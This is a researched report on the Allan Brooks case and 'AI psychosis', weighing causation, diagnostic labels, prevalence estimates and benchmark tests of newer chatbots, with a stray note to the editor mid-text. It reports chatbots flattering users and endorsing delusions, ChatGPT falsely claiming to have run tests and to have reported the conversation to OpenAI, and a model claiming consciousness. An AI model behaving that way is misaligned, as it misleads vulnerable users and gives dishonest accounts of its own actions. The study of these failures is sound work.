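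A rival model, in which chatbots echoed users' delusions without affecting them, fitted the logs significantly worse. This counts against the idea that people like Brooks simply talk themselves into false beliefs. But Mehta and colleagues say they have not proved causation, since their method only tests whether one side's messages help predict the other's. Something outside the chat, such as sleepless nights, could affect what a user types and so distort the estimates. The labels are also rough. When the AI model marked a user's message as delusional, a majority of human raters agreed only about two-thirds of the time.

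### The two Gemini checks

Brooks unintentionally ran a small experiment by consulting Gemini twice. Its first response was conditional praise, and its second was a dismissal. According to Milton, Brooks first consulted Gemini shortly after ChatGPT warned him about surveillance, and ChatGPT wholeheartedly agreed with Gemini's praise.

On 24 May Brooks opened a new Gemini chat, having realised that his earlier prompts had been leading. He asked Gemini to suppose that someone had created a framework that let ChatGPT solve complex knapsack problems with record efficiency, and to estimate the odds that it was wrong. Gemini put the chance that the claim was true near zero and suggested that the AI was more likely to be mirroring its user's excitement. When Brooks mentioned the tests that ChatGPT claimed to have run, Gemini told him that ChatGPT had not really solved anything.

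Neutral wording may have rescued Brooks from his false belief, and there is some independent evidence that wording matters. *SWAY* (2026), a paper on measuring sycophancy, cites controlled experiments in which chatbots were more sycophantic towards statements than towards questions, and more so when users wrote in the first person. Brooks's second prompt was a question about a hypothetical, not a first-person statement, so it should have drawn less flattery for both reasons.

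But the second check was also in a new chat, where Gemini had no earlier enthusiastic replies to stay consistent with. If a chatbot's earlier replies influence its later ones as strongly as they seem to in the logs, a new chat could have changed the answer even with the old wording. Milton does not say whether the first check was also in a new chat. If it was, the new chat cannot explain the difference, but if Brooks asked in an existing conversation, the wording and the chat both changed.

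The questions were different too. Gemini's first answer described what would follow if the theory were right, and its second judged whether it was right. The two answers are compatible, since a theory can be almost certainly false and still be worthy of Einstein if true. Chatbots can also answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single reply to each question is little evidence. Separating the explanations would require asking Gemini leading and neutral versions of the same question many times, in both new and long-running chats.

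An older case shows that getting a chatbot out of a story doesn't always require a new chat. In 2023 the journalist Kevin Roose spent two hours talking to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which declared its love for him. Roine and colleagues point out that it went back to sounding like a search engine when he asked, in the same conversation, for help buying a rake. But Roose had changed the subject, while Brooks's questions to ChatGPT about whether he was delusional kept the conversation focused on the story.

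We also can't tell from the checks how much of the change came from Brooks himself. By 24 May the astronomers' silence was already bothering him, and he had set out to ask a fairer question. He might have dismissed the same answer from Gemini a week earlier, as he had dismissed his brother's.

### Trigger, accelerant or sole cause

Psychosis is a state in which a person loses touch with reality. One symptom is delusions, which psychiatric manuals describe as fixed beliefs that do not change in response to contrary evidence. People can be very confident in a false belief without being psychotic, so what caused Brooks's belief is a separate question from whether he was psychotic.

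The transcript is fairly good evidence that ChatGPT helped cause the false belief. ChatGPT named the theory, found uses for it and claimed to have confirmed it. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Brooks believed anything of the kind before 6 May. Without a chatbot he might have had a passing thought about numbers and time, but he probably would not have come to believe that he had broken the world's encryption. But ChatGPT was not the sole cause. His friends were enthusiastic, and Milton reports that he had always felt destined for something greater and told ChatGPT so.

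If he was also ill, the chatbot's part in the illness is much less clear. It could have triggered an episode in someone who was already vulnerable, or worsened one that had started for other reasons. To call it the sole cause, one would have to show that it could cause psychosis in a person with no prior vulnerability. The transcript shows that the belief grew during the conversation, but not what would have happened to his health without it.

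It is uncertain whether Brooks was ill. He told ChatGPT that his brother thought he had "some sort of mania with delusions of grandeur". Roine and her two colleagues write that his experience could be described as "a prime example" of such delusions, but they are literary scholars, and neither they nor the brother were in a position to diagnose him. They also note that the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard predicted something very similar in 2023, when he imagined a person who stays up all night with a chatbot, develops a plan to save the planet and emails it to Al Gore.

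The way the belief ended doesn't decide the matter either. Brooks gave it up after half an hour of argument between two chatbots, which seems quick for a fixed belief, but it had survived his brother's warning and more than a week of near silence from the authorities. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, suggest that many of the cases in the press may resemble acute and transient psychotic disorder, a recognised condition that comes on suddenly and can clear within days or weeks. They offer this as a hypothesis about the cases in general and do not diagnose Brooks. Because the disorder can clear so quickly, a fast recovery is compatible with illness as well as with an ordinary, if extreme, mistake.

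### Is "AI psychosis" a useful category?

*An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) sets out the case for recognising a distinct condition. Naming it could prompt doctors to ask patients about chatbots as routinely as they ask about drugs. It could also give researchers common criteria and help regulators track harm, much as they track the side effects of medicines. It would also put pressure on AI companies.

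These are mostly reasons why a category would be useful, not evidence that the condition exists. The argument that it exists is based on the symptoms. People have long had delusions about machines, but a chatbot can supply some of the delusion's content. Reported cases also seem to differ from established psychotic disorders in some ways. Delusions are common, but hallucinations are rare and seriously disordered thinking is not prominent. People withdraw from their families while becoming intensely sociable with the chatbot.

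Au Yeung and colleagues give almost equal weight to the case against the label. Existing diagnoses may already cover these episodes, with chatbot use recorded as a contributing stress. The evidence comes largely from press stories and individual case reports, so doctors cannot tell how often the chatbot causes the delusion and how often it merely supplies the subject matter. The label may also distract from harms that aren't psychosis, such as emotional dependence. For these reasons they prefer "AI-associated psychosis", which doesn't imply that the chatbot was the cause.

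Nielsen and Osler object more firmly to the label because it lumps together people who fall in love with chatbots, people whose existing illness gets worse and people who become psychotic for the first time, though these groups may need different treatment. People with quite different disorders may all believe that their neighbours are spying on them, so a shared subject doesn't mean that people have the same illness. Delusions about technology aren't new either. In 1810 a doctor described a patient, James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him.

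Their argument about cause is less convincing. They suggest that if chatbots could make healthy people psychotic, we would expect far more cases, given how many people use them. This is evidence against a common effect but not a rare one, and nobody has a reliable count of cases. They make a stronger point when they say that "AI-induced psychosis" is about as informative as "job loss psychosis", because mental illness seldom has a single cause. Even so, they see some political value in the label, as one of the few ways to hold companies to account while regulation is weak.

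They propose that the new danger is "existential drift", in which a person comes to live in an increasingly private reality but still feels that it is shared, because the chatbot seems to share it. This can happen without psychosis or even a delusion. Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, had already used "delusion" broadly to include false beliefs with no clinical diagnosis. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, choose "AI delusions" because the term refers to a symptom without specifying a diagnosis. That term is more accurate than "AI psychosis" for Brooks, because his symptom is much better documented than any illness.

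If Brooks was never psychotic, his case should not be cited as evidence that chatbots cause psychosis. The argument about sycophancy would still hold, and it would apply to more people. The rational user in the Chandra model has no illness and, as far as we know, neither did most of the volunteers who grew surer of the wrong rule. If Brooks was ill, his case would be weaker evidence of the risk to ordinary users and stronger evidence that ChatGPT failed to respond properly to a person who kept asking whether he had lost his mind. A safeguard that detects only symptoms of mental illness could miss a healthy person who is badly misled, whereas one that stops a chatbot from endorsing unproven discoveries would help whether or not the user is ill.

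---

This note is for the editor. I still haven't seen an answer about the DT Next copy of the New York Times article, so this section lacks Toner's "improv machines" remark, Nina Vasan's clinical assessment, the therapist's view and the dispute over cannabis, which leaves the clinical part thinner. I didn't mention cannabis because the report covers Brooks's habits only where experts have publicly disputed them, and that dispute appears only in the copy.

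## How far can one case generalise?

People cite Brooks's case to support three claims: that a chatbot can draw someone into a delusional spiral, that such spirals are common, and that chatbots increase the number of people who become deluded. His transcript is enough to establish the first claim, which needs only one well-documented example. To show that spirals are common, researchers would also have to count the users who came to no harm. They could show that chatbots increase the number of deluded people only if they knew how many would have become deluded without one.

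One of these claims can be true while another is false. Spirals could be common without increasing the total number of people with delusions, if the same people would have come to the same beliefs some other way. Spirals could also be extremely rare and still be caused entirely by the chatbot.

### A survey of readers' friends

In August 2025, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander made an early attempt to count cases in *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He asked readers to take a survey without telling them its subject, so that people with a story to tell would be no more likely to answer. Of the 4,156 who responded, only 1.7% said that they, or anyone among their family, co-workers and 100 closest friends, had shown signs of AI psychosis.

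Alexander assumed that each respondent had about 50 relatives and co-workers, bringing the total to 150 close contacts each and 623,400 altogether. Respondents reported 77 cases among them, or about 1 in 8,000. He treated this as a yearly rate, reasoning that chatbots had been popular for only about a year, and rounded it to 1 in 10,000. ChatGPT had been available for nearly three years by then, so the true yearly rate could be lower.

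Alexander's survey asked people about 150 acquaintances at once. To check this method against known answers, he also asked how many people close to them had an identical twin or were named Michael. The survey gave 0.3% for twins, against a true figure of 0.4%, and 1.2% for Michaels, against 1.3% in the United States.

This is good evidence that 150 was about the right number of contacts, but much weaker evidence that respondents could spot the cases. People know whether a friend is called Michael, but may not know that he spends his nights discussing physics with a chatbot. Alexander accepts this, and describes his figure as an estimate of psychosis severe enough for friends to notice. He also accepts that his readers are unusual. They use AI more than most people and are more open to odd ideas, which could raise the rate, but they are richer and understand the technology better, which could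 lower it.

Respondents described 66 cases clearly enough for Alexander to classify. He set aside six that did not seem psychotic, such as people who treated a chatbot as a romantic partner, and sorted the other 60 into four groups. In 19 cases, the person already had a psychotic illness. Another 19 had a major risk factor, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories. Sixteen had no known risk factor and had merely picked up strange ideas. The last six had no known risk factor and seemed fully psychotic. This last group was a tenth of the 60, so Alexander put the strict rate of AI psychosis at 1 in 100,000 people a year.

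Brooks is the most famous case of AI psychosis, but he may not count as one under the strict definition, because his place in this scheme depends on facts that are still disputed. If he was never psychotic, he belongs with the 16, a group in which Alexander includes a friend who became a "math crackpot". If he was psychotic and had no risk factor, he belongs with the six. An undisclosed risk factor would put him in one of the larger groups.

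The strict estimate is also fragile because it depends on six second-hand descriptions, and chance alone could easily have produced three or ten. Alexander counted a risk factor only when the respondent mentioned one, so some of the six may have had a history their friends didn't know about. The estimate may also miss cases that chatbots caused, because it leaves out everyone with a risk factor, including anyone who would have stayed well without the chatbot. It measures how often people with no apparent vulnerability become psychotic, which is different from how many cases chatbots cause.

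### Would it have happened anyway?

Alexander's most interesting reason for doubt is the case of a relative, a retired businessman with no sign of mental illness, who has long worked on an alternative to the theory of evolution that draws on quantum mechanics. The man resumed this work after a break of some years, apparently with a chatbot's help. Alexander writes that if he had known him less well, he would have assumed the chatbot had caused the theory. He suspects that millions of people have ideas like this, which were invisible until chatbots made them easier to develop.

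This doesn't fit Brooks very well, since he had no known theory of numbers before he asked ChatGPT about pi. But it is a good reason to be cautious about the less detailed press stories, in which a worried relative noticed the chatbot and the delusion at the same time.

In Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse*, the San Francisco psychiatrist Keith Sakata describes 12 patients he saw who were admitted to hospital with severe psychotic symptoms after obsessive chatbot use. Many had earlier mental illness, used drugs or had another risk factor. Sakata concludes that AI "isn't causing psychosis" but is speeding it up and making it more severe. He compares chatbots to cigarettes, which do not give every smoker lung cancer but raise the risk.

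The comparison undercuts his conclusion, because cigarettes do cause lung cancer. If chatbots work the same way, they cause psychosis in some vulnerable people who would otherwise have stayed well, and "not causing" is the wrong description. *The Parallel Consultation* (2026), a review of research on patients' use of chatbots, is more cautious than Sakata. It concludes that existing reports can suggest how a chatbot might reinforce a delusion but cannot establish that it causes psychosis or even makes it worse.

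### OpenAI's estimate

Unlike outsiders, OpenAI can look across all of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, the ethicist Irina Raicu sets this estimate beside the 800 million weekly users that Sam Altman had recently claimed. Together, the figures imply about 560,000 people a week.

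That number is weak evidence about how ChatGPT affects people. Somewhere between 1.5% and 3.5% of people develop a psychotic disorder during their lives, which would be 12 to 28 million of those 800 million users. Even if ChatGPT had no effect, it would be unsurprising for half a million of them to show signs in a given week. OpenAI published no comparison with people who don't use chatbots and did not claim that ChatGPT had caused the symptoms.

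The figure may also be an inaccurate count of symptoms. OpenAI warns that when a condition is rare, even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If 1 person in 10,000 has the condition and the test is right 99% of the time, testing a million people would correctly flag 99 of the 100 who have it and wrongly flag 9,999 who don't. OpenAI gave no error rate for its estimate.

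The 0.07% estimate could also miss cases. OpenAI's guidelines treat isolated delusions as a less severe signal than psychosis or mania, and for much of May 2025 Brooks was writing about mathematics, patents and encryption, so the estimate might not have included him.

### Psychiatric records

Hospital records avoid some of these problems because a clinician has examined the patient. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a Danish study led by Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who predicted such cases in 2023. His team searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including common misspellings. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed their mental health, most commonly through delusions (11 cases). They also found 32 patients who seemed to have used chatbots constructively, for example to understand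 their symptoms or feel less lonely.

Østergaard believes the 38 cases are only a small part of the total, because staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots. He is probably right that the search missed many, but the records can't show how many. Mentions of harmful use rose over the period, and he attributes part of the rise to greater awareness among staff.

In October 2026, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues published *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, for which they searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder whose chatbot use had made their psychosis worse.

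This was the first psychotic episode for 17 of the 28, a significantly higher proportion than the 3 of 17 among psychotic patients who had used AI harmlessly. This difference is the best hint in the records that chatbots matter most when an illness is beginning. But people can be ill before their first psychotic episode, and 24 of the 28 had already had outpatient treatment. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and set off new ones in a previously healthy person in only three. Doctors may also ask more about a patient's recent activities when the psychosis is new, which would produce the same pattern.

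The published rates describe different populations and different events, so Bergson and colleagues are wrong to say that their figure of 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's.

| Source | What it counted | Among whom | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten | Signs of AI psychosis that friends noticed | Respondents' close contacts | 0.012% |
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania, from any cause | ChatGPT users in one week | 0.07% |
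| Aarhus University | Apparent harm of any kind from chatbots | Danish psychiatric patients | 0.07% |
| Bergson and colleagues | Psychosis that a chatbot had worsened | Mental health patients at one US centre | 0.013% |

Psychiatric patients should be at much higher risk than a blog reader's friends, so the near-identical figures from Alexander and Vanderbilt suggest that at least one method is missing cases. Someone who becomes delusional, recovers and never sees a psychiatrist would not appear in either hospital study's records. Neither of those studies compared chatbot users with similar people who did not use them. Until someone does that, the evidence can't show that chatbots raise the number of people who become psychotic.

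### Nineteen chat logs

In the study closest in kind to Brooks's case, Moore and colleagues proposed the term "AI delusions". They collected 391,562 messages from 19 people, some through a public survey and others through Brooks's employer, the Human Line Project. They defined 28 kinds of message, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to have feelings, and had an AI model label every message.

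The model marked 15.5% of users' messages as delusional. It marked 37.5% of chatbot messages as attributing grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and 21.2% as implying that the chatbot was sentient. The paper puts overall sycophancy at more than 70% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 80% in another. Both figures need careful interpretation because they include messages that merely restate what the user said, which made up 36.3% of chatbot messages.

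Much of what happened to Brooks happened to others in the group. Nine of the 19 logs involved pseudoscientific theories, three people felt that someone was watching them, and two wanted to report their discoveries to authorities. This is evidence that his experience was not isolated. The study cannot show how common such experiences are, because everyone in it had reported harm and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. Like the percentages from Adler's classifiers, its findings also lack a comparison with ordinary conversations.

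The study may also not be independent of Brooks. Moore and colleagues thank him for connecting them with participants and mention that some participants had appeared in prominent news stories. They do not say whether his log is one of the 19.

### Why everyone cites Brooks

Brooks's case is an extreme example of a selection effect, the distortion that arises because the cases we hear about differ from those we don't. He kept the whole conversation, recovered, and was willing to let strangers read it. A reporter could also safely call his belief false, which is harder with a spiritual revelation. Few people meet all these conditions, and there is no reason to think those who do are typical.

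The missing cases probably include both worse and milder ones. People who still believe their chatbot don't volunteer for studies of delusion. One of the 19 people in the chat-log study died by suicide, and researchers can learn of a death like that only if someone else provides the log. Many other users must have received the same sort of praise, enjoyed it briefly and forgotten about it, and journalists don't write features about them.

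The Human Line Project's collection of cases has a similar limit. People contact the group because they think a chatbot has harmed them or a relative. Many such reports make it harder to dismiss the problem as a few oddities, but no number of them can show what share of chatbot users are harmed.

Repetition can make the evidence look broader than it is. However many articles and papers discuss Brooks, he is still one case. The chat logs have also been reused. Mehta and colleagues used them to study how users and chatbots influence each other, a third paper built a test for newer models from them, and a fourth team interviewed many of the same people. The four papers answer different questions, but they are not four independent samples.

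Simulations don't add human cases to the evidence. Chandra and colleagues used Brooks to illustrate their mathematical model, so the model can't count as a second case that confirms his. Other researchers write scripts for imaginary delusional users and record how chatbots answer them. This is a reasonable way to test a chatbot, but if the scripts imitate famous cases, a failure shows only that the chatbot can fail as chatbots did in those cases.

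### Do newer chatbots still do this?

Brooks used a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI has since retired. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tests whether newer models behave better. It uses 589 stretches of real conversation, most of them up to 20 messages long, from 18 people who had been through delusional spirals. It gives each model the conversation up to one of the user's messages, including the original chatbot's replies, and asks for the next reply. Another AI model then judges whether the reply shows any of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion.

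In the original conversations, 86.2% of the replies tested for delusional behaviour showed it, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. That comparison overstates the improvement, because the researchers deliberately chose passages in which the original chatbot behaved badly. When they ran GPT-4o again on the same passages, 50.3% of its replies showed the behaviour. The drop from 50.3% to 15.6% is a fairer measure, and it is still large.

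Progress was uneven. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 32.3%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.1%, and a version of xAI's Grok 4.20 did worst, at about 70%. Every model showed at least some of the behaviours.

Replies got worse in longer conversations. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Brooks's conversation ran to more than a million words, so a test on 20 messages may make any model look better than it is. The test also leaves out cross-chat memory, and because each reply responded to a fixed script, it cannot show whether a better answer early on would have stopped the spiral. However, a newer model might never have led a user into such a conversation.

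In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) also found differences between model generations when research assistants read simulated conversations. One research assistant noted that GPT-4o had claimed to be conscious and told the user to "stay with me", while another thought GPT-5 understood its position as a machine. Such judgements can be difficult. One reader first thought GPT-5 was reinforcing a delusion, then reread the conversation and decided the model was repeating itself in elaborate language.

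Anthropic's figures for its chatbot Claude suggest that the remaining sycophancy is more common on some topics than others. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) examined a random sample of a million conversations, about 6% of which sought personal guidance. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

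These are a company's measurements of its own product, and they don't cover people who think they have made a mathematical discovery. But they are consistent with Brooks's account of the spiritual and personal delusions he says he meets at the Human Line Project. Developers can train a model to check a mathematical claim because it has a right answer, which spiritual and personal claims often lack. Brooks's case may therefore be a better guide to how ChatGPT failed in 2025 than to how chatbots are most likely to fail now.

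### Rare harms at scale

Even if the sceptics are right that the rate is low, many people could be affected. If a billion people use chatbots and Alexander's strict rate applies to them, about 10,000 a year would become fully psychotic with no known risk factor. His looser rate would give 100,000. Both figures could be too low, since he counted all of his respondents' contacts, including those who never use a chatbot. Some of these people would have become ill anyway, but this would be a serious public health problem even if chatbots caused only a modest fraction of the cases.

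Some lessons of the case don't depend on how common such cases are. Air accident investigators can find a faulty part in the wreckage of one plane without knowing how often such planes crash. Similarly, Brooks's case showed that ChatGPT had falsely claimed to have reported their conversation to OpenAI, and that OpenAI replied inadequately when he complained. Both failures needed fixing, however many users they affected.

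The rate of cases like Brooks's does matter for remedies with larger downsides. A chatbot that challenged every unusual idea might have stopped Brooks on the first night, but it would also lecture novelists, philosophers and people like Alexander's relative, who seems to be doing no harm. One case isn't enough to tell whether the benefit to people like Brooks would outweigh the burden on everyone else.

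Companies are also unlikely to learn about these failures from their usual feedback. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports on an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations, which found rare cases where Claude undermined a user's ability to make decisions. The affected users at first rated those conversations positively.
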